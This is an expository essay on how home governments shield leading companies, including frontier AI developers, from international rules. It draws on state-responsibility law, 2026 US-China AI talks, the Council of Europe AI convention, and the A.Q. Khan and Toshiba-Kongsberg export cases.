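# Home governments shielding leading AI companies from international accountability

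## What it means for a government to shield a company, and which AI limits exist

A government shields a company when it declines to investigate or penalize that company for breaking an international rule, or stops others from doing so. This is usually the home government, meaning the government of the state where the company has its headquarters and whose law primarily governs it. Governments have long shielded companies in cases involving nuclear and missile exports, trade controls and foreign bribery. The problem now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because the leading ones are American or Chinese and both governments rely on them in their rivalry with each other.

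A treaty binds the states that join it but rarely binds companies directly, so each state has to write the rule into its own law and then license, inspect and prosecute its own firms. Enforcement therefore falls to a government that may buy the offender's products, need its exports or take pride in it. A company valued in these ways is called a national champion. Other governments can protest, but the company's engineers, records and machines are on the home government's territory, and foreign investigators need its consent to reach them.

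### When a state answers for what a company did

The standard text on state responsibility, the body of law that applies here, is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of jurists whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law. The Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001. States have never turned them into a treaty, but international courts cite them regularly. Their basic rule is that a state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not cover companies, because the Commission confined them to states and excluded "other non-State entities". A firm's liability for its part in a breach normally falls under domestic law.

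Developers measure the size of a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Suppose a treaty forbids any run of more than 10²⁷ operations without an international agency's approval, and a developer in a member state carries out a run of 4 × 10²⁷ without telling anyone. The state itself may be in breach, either because the developer's conduct is attributable to it or because it failed to exercise due diligence.

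Attribution means treating the developer's run as the state's own act. Under the Commission's articles, this happens if the developer is an organ of the state, such as a ministry's laboratory (Article 4), or was using governmental powers that a statute had given it (Article 5). It also happens if the developer acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or if the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11). The state would therefore breach the treaty if its defence ministry ordered the run and set its size, or if its cabinet learned of the run halfway through, took over the data centre and told the engineers to finish.

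The usual ties between a government and a private developer would not be enough to make the developer's conduct an act of the state. The Commission's commentary treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state directs the conduct in question. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that American money, training and equipment for the contra rebels did not make the rebels' abuses American acts, because the United States had not had effective control of the operations concerned. By the same reasoning, a subsidy or a large government contract would not make the hypothetical training run an act of the state. A minister's praise for the model would not do so either, since the commentary distinguishes adopting conduct from merely endorsing it.

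If attribution fails, the state may still be responsible for its own negligence. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent, investigate and punish private conduct that breaches its obligations. It is a duty of effort, so a state can meet it and still fail to stop the breach. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on a shared river, the Court held that the duty requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance against public and private operators. In the invented case, the state would be in breach if its regulator had seen the developer's chip orders and power bills, understood them and done nothing. It would probably not be in breach if it had a licensing law, audited large data centres, missed a well-hidden run and prosecuted the developer once the facts came out.

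A state that is at first responsible only for failing to prevent wrongdoing can later become responsible for the wrongdoing itself. The International Court of Justice found that the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 was not Iran's act, though Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. It found that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and the authorities had decided to continue it. A government that protects a developer by taking over the forbidden project likewise risks making the project its own act.

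These rules give a government reasons both to pursue an offending company and to shield it. If the company acted alone, prosecuting it is the government's best defence. But the duty depends on what officials knew or should have known, which gives them a reason not to investigate closely. And if the government was behind the training run, admitting the company's breach means admitting its own. The penalty for negligence may also be slight. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide and to hand over the wanted general Ratko Mladić. It ordered Serbia to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal but awarded Bosnia no money.

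A duty to police AI developers has to come from a treaty or some other rule of international law, because the 2001 articles do not create one. The textbook chapter *State responsibility* explains that once such a duty exists, the general rules apply to any breach, even if the treaty provides no remedies of its own. Where the general rules conflict with a treaty's "tailor-made" system, the treaty's system will usually prevail. An injured state could demand an end to the breach, claim reparation and take proportionate countermeasures. The home government could not defend itself by arguing that its own statutes left it powerless.

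### The forms that shielding takes

Governments have many ways to protect a company. In rough order from mild to strong, and with the invented developer as the example, they are:

- Denying the breach. The home government tells others that the run never took place, sometimes before anyone has checked.
- Delaying. It promises an inquiry, asks for more evidence, and lets the matter wait until the model is on sale and foreign attention has moved on.
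- Refusing access to people or records. It bars inspectors from the data centre, or turns down a request for mutual legal assistance, which is the help that one state gives another's criminal investigation, usually under a treaty that lists grounds for refusal.
- Punishing lightly. It fines the developer less than the model earns, or charges one employee and leaves the company alone. A token penalty can also get in the way of a heavier one abroad, where the law bars a second punishment for the same offence.
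- Lobbying against foreign penalties. Its diplomats press another government to drop a fine or lift sanctions.
- Intervening in foreign courts. It files briefs on the company's side, or forbids the company to hand over documents that a foreign judge has ordered it to produce.
- Retaliating. It answers a penalty on the company with tariffs, visa bans or export cut-offs against the country that imposed it.

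These acts are ordered by how openly a government commits itself and how much it is willing to lose, not by how well they work. Where no outsider can inspect a data centre, a flat denial may protect the developer as well as a trade war would. Several of these acts are lawful and ordinary. For example, any government may argue against a foreign fine, and doing so is not wrong if the fine is baseless.

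Shielding can be hard to tell from an honest dispute. Two governments can look at the same electricity data and disagree in good faith about the size of a training run. Both may claim jurisdiction over a developer that has its offices in one country and rents its chips in the other. The closest thing to a legal test is Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It allows the Court to take up a case if the state that has jurisdiction is unwilling to prosecute genuinely. Signs of unwillingness are proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay, and a lack of independence or impartiality, where the delay or bias is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice. The Statute covers individuals accused of atrocities, not companies, but its test is a useful model because it is based on inferring intent from conduct.

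The same approach gives some practical signs of whether a government is shielding a company. A government that really doubts the facts should want them settled, so it will share records, admit a neutral expert or state what evidence would change its mind. A government that objects only to foreign jurisdiction will normally open its own case. If a government does neither, or if its story changes each time new evidence appears, shielding is the more likely explanation. Shielding is also more likely if the government rejects a legal argument when defending its own company but uses it against foreign ones. A motive to protect the company is weaker evidence, because a government with such a motive can still be right about the facts.

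Shielding is hardest to identify when secrecy is at stake. A government could reasonably fear that inspectors from a rival state would copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so refusing to let them in would be weak evidence of shielding. It would matter more whether the government offered a substitute, such as sealed computer logs or inspectors from a third country. Some disputes will still be ambiguous.

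The cases come from fields as different as uranium enrichment and bribery, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. Which rule did the company break, and did that rule bind the home government? What did the government know, and when? What did it then do? What could outsiders do, with or without its help? How did the matter end for the company and for the government? The question about knowledge separates governments that ignored a violation from those that a company deceived. The question about outsiders matters because, if a government acts only under threat of sanctions, its action is weak evidence of how it would behave without pressure.

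### International limits on AI in December 2026

An international limit is a rule agreed between states that restricts what anyone may build, train, sell or release. No binding limit of this kind applies to frontier AI development, so no government can yet shield a developer from one. Researchers have proposed treaties that would create such a limit. The disputes over American and Chinese AI companies in 2025 and 2026 involved other kinds of rules, so they are evidence about a future AI limit only by analogy.

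Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. They treat it as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which they read as requiring states to regulate. If they are right, a state that let a developer run extreme risks could already be failing in due diligence. But they concede that the principle's exact legal contours are still debated. A duty to regulate also sets no threshold that a company could exceed. It would be hard to prove that a government had breached the duty if it had passed some AI law, however weak.

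The two leading AI powers have so far agreed on talks. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while China's State Council described an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to adopt Trump's term, "super intelligence". The notice from China's state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses only "artificial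 intelligence".

Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also appears to leave each government to report on its own companies, so a government could protect a developer by keeping quiet. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

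Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A longer version of the same story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reluctance is relevant to whether Washington would accept a limit on its own developers, let alone enforce one.

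After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on his account alone. He said at one point that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another, much more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Both versions cover how armed forces use AI and place no limits on what developers train. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

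States have concluded one binding treaty on AI, and it binds private companies only weakly. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States but not China. Only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations.

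Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to all other companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks they create, and it may change its declaration at any time. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will apply the principles exclusively through its AI Act and related EU law.

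The United States was largely responsible for this arrangement. Hoxtell recounts that the European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. American negotiators insisted on the reverse as a condition for signing, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan. Their reason was defensible: Congress had passed no general AI law, and the executive had little authority over private firms. The companies evidently saw little to fear, since their attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after the consolidated draft came out in July 2023. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. A government can protect its companies earlier and more easily this way, while the treaty is still a draft, though this is not shielding in the strict sense because a company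 cannot breach a rule that does not apply to it.

Even a party that applied every principle to its companies would face little outside scrutiny. The convention provides for periodic consultation, reports by each party on how it has carried out its obligations, and help with the "friendly settlement" of disputes, but not for inspections or penalties. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption would probably cover the invented developer's secret run at four times the limit, because the developer had not released the model.

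## Pakistan and the A.Q. Khan network

In Pakistan, the national champion was a state laboratory and its celebrated founder, Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who gave the country the means to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. For well over a decade he also sold that technology to other countries. After the sales came to light, he apologized on television, and Pakistan's military ruler, President Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. The government kept Khan under house arrest for five years and repeatedly refused to let foreign investigators question him.

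### What the network sold and how outsiders exposed it

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that bombs need. Gas centrifuges concentrate that isotope by spinning uranium in gas form at very high speed, and thousands of them working together can produce fuel for a weapon. Khan learned the technology in the Netherlands while working for a subcontractor of the European enrichment consortium Urenco. According to *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The next year Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto put him in charge of enrichment, at what became Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). By the mid-1980s Khan was reportedly ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and he began to export the surplus.

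Iran reportedly received more than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies up to 1995. Libya, which wanted a complete enrichment programme, received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, ordered parts for 10,000 of a more advanced model in 2000, and had blueprints for a bomb by early 2002. Khan reportedly earned over $100 million from Libya alone. The North Korean sales are the least certain. According to *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, Khan confessed in writing to supplying about two dozen centrifuges with drawings and technical data. These were too few to make fuel for a bomb, but North Korean engineers could copy them.

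The discoveries that broke up the network all came from outside Pakistan. In October 2003 Western authorities intercepted the *BBC China*, a German cargo ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts, and the network had shipped them through Dubai. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December and began to disclose its foreign purchases to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection body. Iran had also told the agency that its technology came from Pakistan, which prompted the Pakistani government to open an inquiry in November, Fox News reported.

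### From the inquiry to the pardon and release

The government had acted against Khan once before, without prosecuting him. In March 2001 it forced him to retire from KRL and gave him a ceremonial adviser's title. According to Laufer, Musharraf later admitted that suspicion of illegal exports had been a critical factor in the decision.

During the new inquiry the authorities detained about a dozen of Khan's colleagues, and in January 2004 Musharraf called people who spread nuclear technology "enemies of the state". Meanwhile, officials were negotiating with Khan. PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004) cites a Washington Post report that Khan agreed to speak in return for a promise that he would not be prosecuted. The Post's sources were a cabinet minister and another person involved in the talks. Khan confessed in English on 4 February 2004, taking full responsibility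 and saying there had been "never ever any kind of authorization" from the government.

Musharraf announced the pardon on 5 February, after the cabinet and the body that controls the nuclear arsenal had recommended it. "Whatever I have done, I have tried to shield him," he said, but "one has to balance between international requirements and shielding." He added, "You cannot shield a hero and damage the nation." At the same news conference he refused to allow an independent inquiry, give documents to the IAEA or accept UN monitoring of the nuclear programme, but he invited IAEA officials to come and talk and promised to "tell them everything".

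Within days the foreign ministry said that the pardon covered only the charges to which Khan had confessed. The Washington Times (2004) quoted US secretary of state Colin Powell calling it "a conditional amnesty". The government could still bring other charges, which gave it leverage over Khan. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the authorities had restricted his movements and were still holding about seven other scientists and three officials.

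Foreign governments could send Khan questions but could not interview him in person. Washington gave its questions to the Pakistani government, which passed them to Khan and sent back what it said were his replies. "We are not even sure that the answers came from Dr. Khan," the American congressman Gary Ackerman said at a May 2006 hearing (House Committee on International Relations, *The A.Q. Khan Network*, 2006). Pakistan was more helpful on a narrower technical matter, tracing particles of enriched uranium that inspectors had found in Iran. In September 2005 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, credited its "active cooperation" in that work. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) quotes his remark, though the study, written for an Indian defence institute, is otherwise hostile to Pakistan.

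In spring 2006 the government released the last detainee, Mohammad Farooq, who had allegedly coordinated the network's foreign suppliers. It had prosecuted no one. On 2 May a foreign ministry spokesperson said that "this chapter is closed". Later that month Dawn reported the ministry's settled position that Pakistan would investigate any new information itself but would not let foreigners question Khan. When the opposition leader Benazir Bhutto promised in 2007 to give the IAEA direct access to him if she returned to office, the government rejected the idea the next day.

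Musharraf lost power in 2008, and on 6 February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared Khan a "free citizen". The Arms Control Association's *Abdul Qadeer Khan Freed From House Arrest* states that the court had found the smuggling charges impossible to prove. But the one-page order, quoted in Dawn's *Court orders release of Dr A.Q. Khan* (2009), reads more like a settlement, because it disposed of Khan's petition according to an annex that he and the government had agreed to keep secret. Gul's *Pakistan frees nuclear scientist AQ Khan* (2009) also describes an out-of-court deal.

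The government treated the matter as open when it wanted to restrain Khan. After newspapers reported that he had offered nuclear aid to Iraq and Iran, its lawyers asked the High Court for permission to investigate him and to bar him from speaking to the foreign press, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistani Government Seeks to Investigate A.Q. Khan's Activities*. Yet when the United States renewed its request for access to Khan in September 2010, the foreign ministry replied that he was "a closed chapter" (Yousaf, 2010, *FO rules out foreign access to AQ Khan*).

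### Why the government protected him

Khan was extremely popular. Many Pakistanis credited him with the bomb that deterred India, newspapers called for a pardon, and opposition groups had planned nationwide protests in his support. A trial would have been dangerous for a military ruler who was already unpopular with Islamists for siding with the United States.

Khan's popularity explains his pardon better than it explains the refusal of access to him, since IAEA officials could have questioned him in private. Secrecy better explains the refusal. The suppliers and front companies that served Khan's customers had first served Pakistan's own weapons programme. Musharraf told The Washington Times (2010) that "the massive network was of the Pakistan government and our intelligence", though he allowed that Khan might have had a separate network for his exports. David Albright, a physicist who tracks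 nuclear smuggling, told the 2006 hearing that Pakistan had refused to tell investigators which items it had bought through the network. A thorough foreign inquiry would have exposed channels that Pakistan may still have been using. Another witness, the former Senate aide Leonard Weiss, cited press reports of a European intelligence document from July 2005 that described extensive Pakistani efforts to buy nuclear and missile parts.

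The government may also have been protecting the army, since a trial could have implicated its senior officers. This motive is hard to separate from the need for secrecy, because the army controlled the weapons programme. But Pakistan kept refusing access to Khan after Musharraf left office, so Musharraf's own fear of exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether the state knew

Pakistan's official position since 2004 has been that Khan acted without the state's knowledge. Several facts make this hard to believe. Soldiers guarded his laboratory, KRL, and military personnel from KRL travelled with him to North Korea. IISS judged that the centrifuges probably went there on chartered Pakistani air force flights. In 1999 the government published an advertisement explaining how to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges.

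Khan gave conflicting accounts of what Pakistan's government and army knew. In a 2003 letter to his wife, written when he expected to be arrested, he said the military had full knowledge of his dealings with North Korea, Libya and Iran. According to a Washington Post report that Mishra cites, Khan told investigators in early 2004 that Musharraf and two earlier army chiefs had known of and approved the North Korean deals. One of those chiefs, Jehangir Karamat, denied any knowledge. Khan then cleared the government completely in his televised confession. In May 2008 he retracted the confession, saying it was "not of my own free will", as Trend's *Khan retracts nuclear confession* (2008) reported. At about the same time, according to Time, he dismissed reports that he had helped smuggle nuclear secrets as "Western rubbish". Two months later he said the army had "complete knowledge" of a shipment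 of equipment on a North Korean plane, which Musharraf's spokesman denied. Khan had strong reasons to make each statement when he made it, so his word alone establishes little about what the state knew.

Geo News' *Widow reveals AQ Khan was betrayed after his confession* (2025) quotes Khan's widow, Hendrina, as saying that he "accepted the role of scapegoat" because Musharraf had promised him a complete pardon and only limited house arrest, and that the terms changed within days. She is not a neutral witness, but her account fits the 2004 reports of a bargain. It is weaker evidence about who ordered the sales, because the government could have wanted such a confession either to hide its own guilt or to limit embarrassment over sales it had not ordered.

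There is also evidence that Khan worked largely for himself. Successive governments had given him extraordinary freedom, and the IISS found no sign that anyone had clearly directed him to supply Iran. The Libyan deal was mostly a private business, with parts from Malaysia, Turkey, Europe and South Africa. Dawn reported that a retired general who headed the military's nuclear planning division called the evidence against Khan irrefutable. Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS dossier, concluded in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007) that Khan was both a government representative and an independent businessman, to degrees that varied by deal. According to the dossier, it is logical to assume that Pakistani intelligence knew more than the government has admitted, but knowing of a sale is not the same as authorizing it.

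This is a fair reading of the evidence, but if suspicion of illegal exports contributed to Khan's removal in March 2001, Musharraf's government had more than two years to investigate before the *BBC China* sailed. During that time the network delivered the bomb blueprints to Libya and began shipping the Malaysian parts. Musharraf has also said that he first learned of the exports from the Americans in 2003, a claim that Husain Haqqani, later Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, called "incredible". A state that had promised to control such exports would have found it hard to show due diligence on these facts, even if no general had approved a sale.

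### Why Washington accepted the outcome

The United States had considerable leverage. By 2006 it was giving Pakistan about $700 million a year, had named it a major non-NATO ally and was preparing to sell it F-16 fighters. It made none of this conditional on access to Khan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and against al-Qaeda, and it feared what might follow if Musharraf fell. "Without Musharraf, the whole war on terror would be compromised," the Pakistani analyst Talat Masood said at the time of the pardon. Edward Royce, the Republican who chaired the 2006 hearing, wanted more pressure on Pakistan but agreed that the pressure should not destabilize a nuclear-armed country where radical Islamists might seize power.

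The day before Khan confessed, the White House accepted Musharraf's assurance that his government was not involved. The administration sent no witness to the 2006 hearing, and a House committee had already voted down Ackerman's proposal to block military sales until Pakistan gave a complete account of the network. Weiss saw this as a repeat of the 1980s. He had drafted one of the laws under which the United States cut off aid to Pakistan in the late 1970s over its nuclear programme, and had watched the US government set those laws aside when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

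American restraint also had a motive unrelated to Pakistan. Albright testified that for over a year the United States had ignored requests for legal assistance from Swiss prosecutors, who were pursuing Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked for the network. Urs Tinner later said he had helped the CIA stop supplies to Libya. The Swiss government destroyed the Tinner files, which included an advanced weapon design, over the objections of prosecutors and defence lawyers. According to the Arms Control Association, a Swiss parliamentary report supported the suspicion that the government had done so under American pressure, but also faulted the Swiss for not accepting an American offer to take the files and separate out the dangerous parts. Intelligence services may have as much reason as a home government to keep a case out of court.

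Washington turned instead to measures that did not need Pakistan's consent. In 2003 it sanctioned KRL for missile deals but said it lacked the evidence to do so for nuclear ones. In January 2009 it announced sanctions on 13 people and three private companies linked to the network. The U.S. State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) barred them from American government contracts, banned imports from them for two years and froze any American property that ten of them held. Three of the 13 people, including Khan and Farooq, were Pakistani, but none of the companies was. In a leaked cable, the U.S. State Department (2009) told the embassy in Islamabad to stress that no government would face sanctions. The 2009 sanctions came five years after Khan's confession and probably had little effect on him, as he was living under guard in Islamabad.

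The UN Security Council responded more broadly with *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted on 28 April 2004. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or trade in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain export controls backed by civil or criminal penalties. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The definition therefore covers an official who sells state technology without permission, but not one whose government admits that it authorized the sale. The Khan affair was only one cause of the resolution. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, notes that an American draft was circulating among the Council's permanent members in December 2003, two months before Khan's confession.

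The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all member states, including those outside the relevant treaties. But each government is responsible for enforcing it. States report to a committee on what they have done, but they are not obliged to hand over a suspect or let foreign investigators question one. Fitzpatrick regretted that the resolution also set no common standard for export controls.

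### What Pakistan changed

Pakistan's earlier export rules had large gaps. Lin points out in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* that regulations issued in 2000 automatically exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence. Khan does not seem to have needed the exemption, because hardly anyone supervised him. An aide to Musharraf said Khan had "a complete blank check".

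Pakistan shielded Khan but still closed off much of what had made his exports possible. In September 2004 its parliament passed a new law, with American and Japanese help, that punished illegal exports of nuclear or biological technology with up to 14 years in prison, a fine of five million rupees (about $86,500) and the loss of all property. The law also called for an oversight board and required exporters to keep records. The foreign minister said it would not apply retroactively to Khan and his colleagues. IISS judged that many of the reforms appeared to have worked well, that the nuclear arsenal was now under robust control and that KRL did only enrichment. In 2006 Albright argued that the government had yet to put an effective control system into practice, and that such a system required prosecutions. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that no network quite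 like Khan's has appeared in the past two decades.

### How far the comparison with an AI developer holds

Khan ran a state laboratory, while most frontier AI developers are private companies whose conduct a government can more easily disown under the rules of attribution. Pakistan was also hiding its own purchases, and a government whose private developer had broken a limit without official help would have less to conceal, so the case may exaggerate how far such a government would go to protect the developer. Khan's sales to Libya are the closest parallel, since Fitzpatrick described them as almost exclusively private and beyond state control. Musharraf's pardon covered those sales too.

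The law also differed because Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. Khan's exports therefore did not put Pakistan in breach of the treaty, which gave the IAEA no right to question him. Khan relied on this in 2008 when he said of the agency, "I am under no obligation." Resolution 1540 came almost three months after the pardon. The case cannot show whether Pakistan would have behaved differently if it had signed a treaty with inspection rights.

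Prestige was only one reason that members of the network escaped punishment. IISS called Pakistan "hardly exceptional" in this respect, as most of Khan's foreign accomplices were still free in 2007 and only three had gone to prison. These accomplices were engineers and middlemen whom nobody regarded as heroes, but weak laws, poor evidence and intelligence secrets protected them.

The case more firmly supports the point that foreign governments depend on the home government even when they already know a great deal. A Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983, but an appeal overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. Dutch prosecutors then dropped the matter because they could neither serve him with a summons in Pakistan nor recover the documents he had taken there. Twenty years later the United States had the ship's cargo, Libya's records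 and Khan's public confession, but still could not question him directly. It could have penalized Pakistan for refusing, but it cared more about getting Pakistan's help on other matters.

Outsiders got even that far because Khan shipped his goods by sea and his customers talked. A developer that trained a forbidden model in its own data centre might have no shipments for outsiders to seize, and no customers for them to question until it released the model.

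## Japan, Norway and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales to the Soviet Union

The United States had leverage over Pakistan and chose not to use it. In 1987 it pressed two closer allies, Japan and Norway, much harder, after learning that companies there had sold forbidden machine tools and computers to a Soviet shipyard. Japan's trade ministry had rejected the accusation for about a year, but it punished the Japanese company soon after the story reached American newspapers. Japanese officials then helped the parent company, Toshiba, fight American sanctions. Norway admitted the breach sooner, but its ministers also lobbied to protect Kongsberg from foreign penalties.

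### What CoCom was and what the companies sold

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. Through it, the United States and its allies, 16 countries in all by 1987, agreed on which goods to keep from communist states. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) calls it a "gentlemen's agreement". It had no treaty basis, its decisions had to be unanimous, and a member that ignored one faced no penalty. The secretariat had about a dozen people, so national ministries, customs officers and police did all the enforcement. A government that let a forbidden export through broke a political promise, not a legal obligation, so the law of state responsibility did not apply.

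The national laws behind CoCom were also weak. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) could restrict exports only for economic reasons, not to honour CoCom's lists. MITI continued to enforce the lists, and exporters rarely objected, according to Nomos Corporation's *Japan's Strategic Trade Controls*. In Norway, breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime, but lying to the trade ministry on an export application was.

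In 1979 or 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links, sought machines that could cut large ship propellers. A small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker 50.8% owned by the electronics company Toshiba Corporation. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape propellers up to 11 metres across. A milling machine carves metal with a rotating cutter, and the more axes it can control at once, the more complex the curves it can cut. These machines controlled nine axes, although CoCom allowed exports of machines that controlled no more than two. A more precisely shaped propeller can be quieter, which makes a submarine harder for navies to detect by sound.

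The Soviet buyers insisted that the numerical controllers, the computers that steer the cutters, come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer. Kongsberg's contract was worth about $2 million, according to Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. Toshiba Machine told MITI it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told Norway's trade ministry that its controllers were a permitted two-axis version. The equipment went instead to the city's Baltic shipyard, where staff from both companies helped get it running. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, passing them off as drilling machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

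### From denial to punishment in Japan

In December 1985 a Wako Koeki employee, Kazuo Kumagai, described the sale in a letter to CoCom, reportedly after Toshiba Machine refused to pay for his silence. Some American officials have said instead that they pieced the story together from several clues. The Tokyo District Court found in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) that the people behind the sale responded to the letter by agreeing to destroy documents and submit a false report to MITI.

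*The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on the affair, describes what the Japanese government did next as "foot-dragging". The United States made a formal complaint in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied the allegation. In December Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, presented fuller intelligence. Japan rejected that complaint too, using information supplied by Toshiba. The Americans then raised the matter at a high-level CoCom meeting in January 1987, and Japan issued another denial in February or March. It opened an investigation in April, after reports had begun to appear in the American press and Congress had taken an interest, and admitted the violation between May and July.

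Toshiba Machine had deceived MITI. The court found that officials normally assumed export applications were truthful, that they trusted the large trading house involved, and that the company had delayed the government's response. Deception explains the denial in early 1986 better than the later ones. By December the United States, Japan's main ally, had made the same accusation twice, and the Japanese government was still relying on the company's own account. MITI took the company's denials at face value, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*. A police official told the newspaper that when his agency used to ask MITI about suspicious exports, "they always said the thing was not against Cocom." MITI's main task was to promote trade, and it had little reason to look for violations.

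Wrubel cites Japanese and American press reports of a more serious allegation, that MITI staff had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around CoCom's rules. In its judgment, the court treated the officials as having been deceived by the company, so these reports remain unproven. On the available evidence, MITI believed the company too readily, which protected it for a year about as well as a deliberate cover-up would have.

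Once the government changed course, it acted quickly. Toshiba Machine's president left on 15 May 1987, and three other executives also resigned. For a year from 22 May, MITI barred the company from trading with the communist countries on CoCom's list. This was the longest ban the law allowed, though MITI later lifted it for China. King's College London cites an estimate that the ban cost Toshiba Machine over $100 million, or 12% of its exports. C. Itoh, the trading house that had handled the sale, lost the right to export machine tools to communist countries for three months. By early July the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation had also resigned. The chairman said the US Senate's actions had not prompted his decision.

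The criminal penalties were much lighter. On 22 March 1988 the court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences, ten months for Ryuzo Hayashi and a year for Hiroaki Tanimura. Prosecutors could not charge anyone with selling the milling machines because the three-year time limit had run out before the arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The charges covered only two deliveries from the summer of 1984: 12 cutter heads that had cost 23.4 million yen to make, and software and manuals worth 739,000 yen. The four nine-axis machines had been worth about 4.1 billion yen, some 2,000 times the fine.

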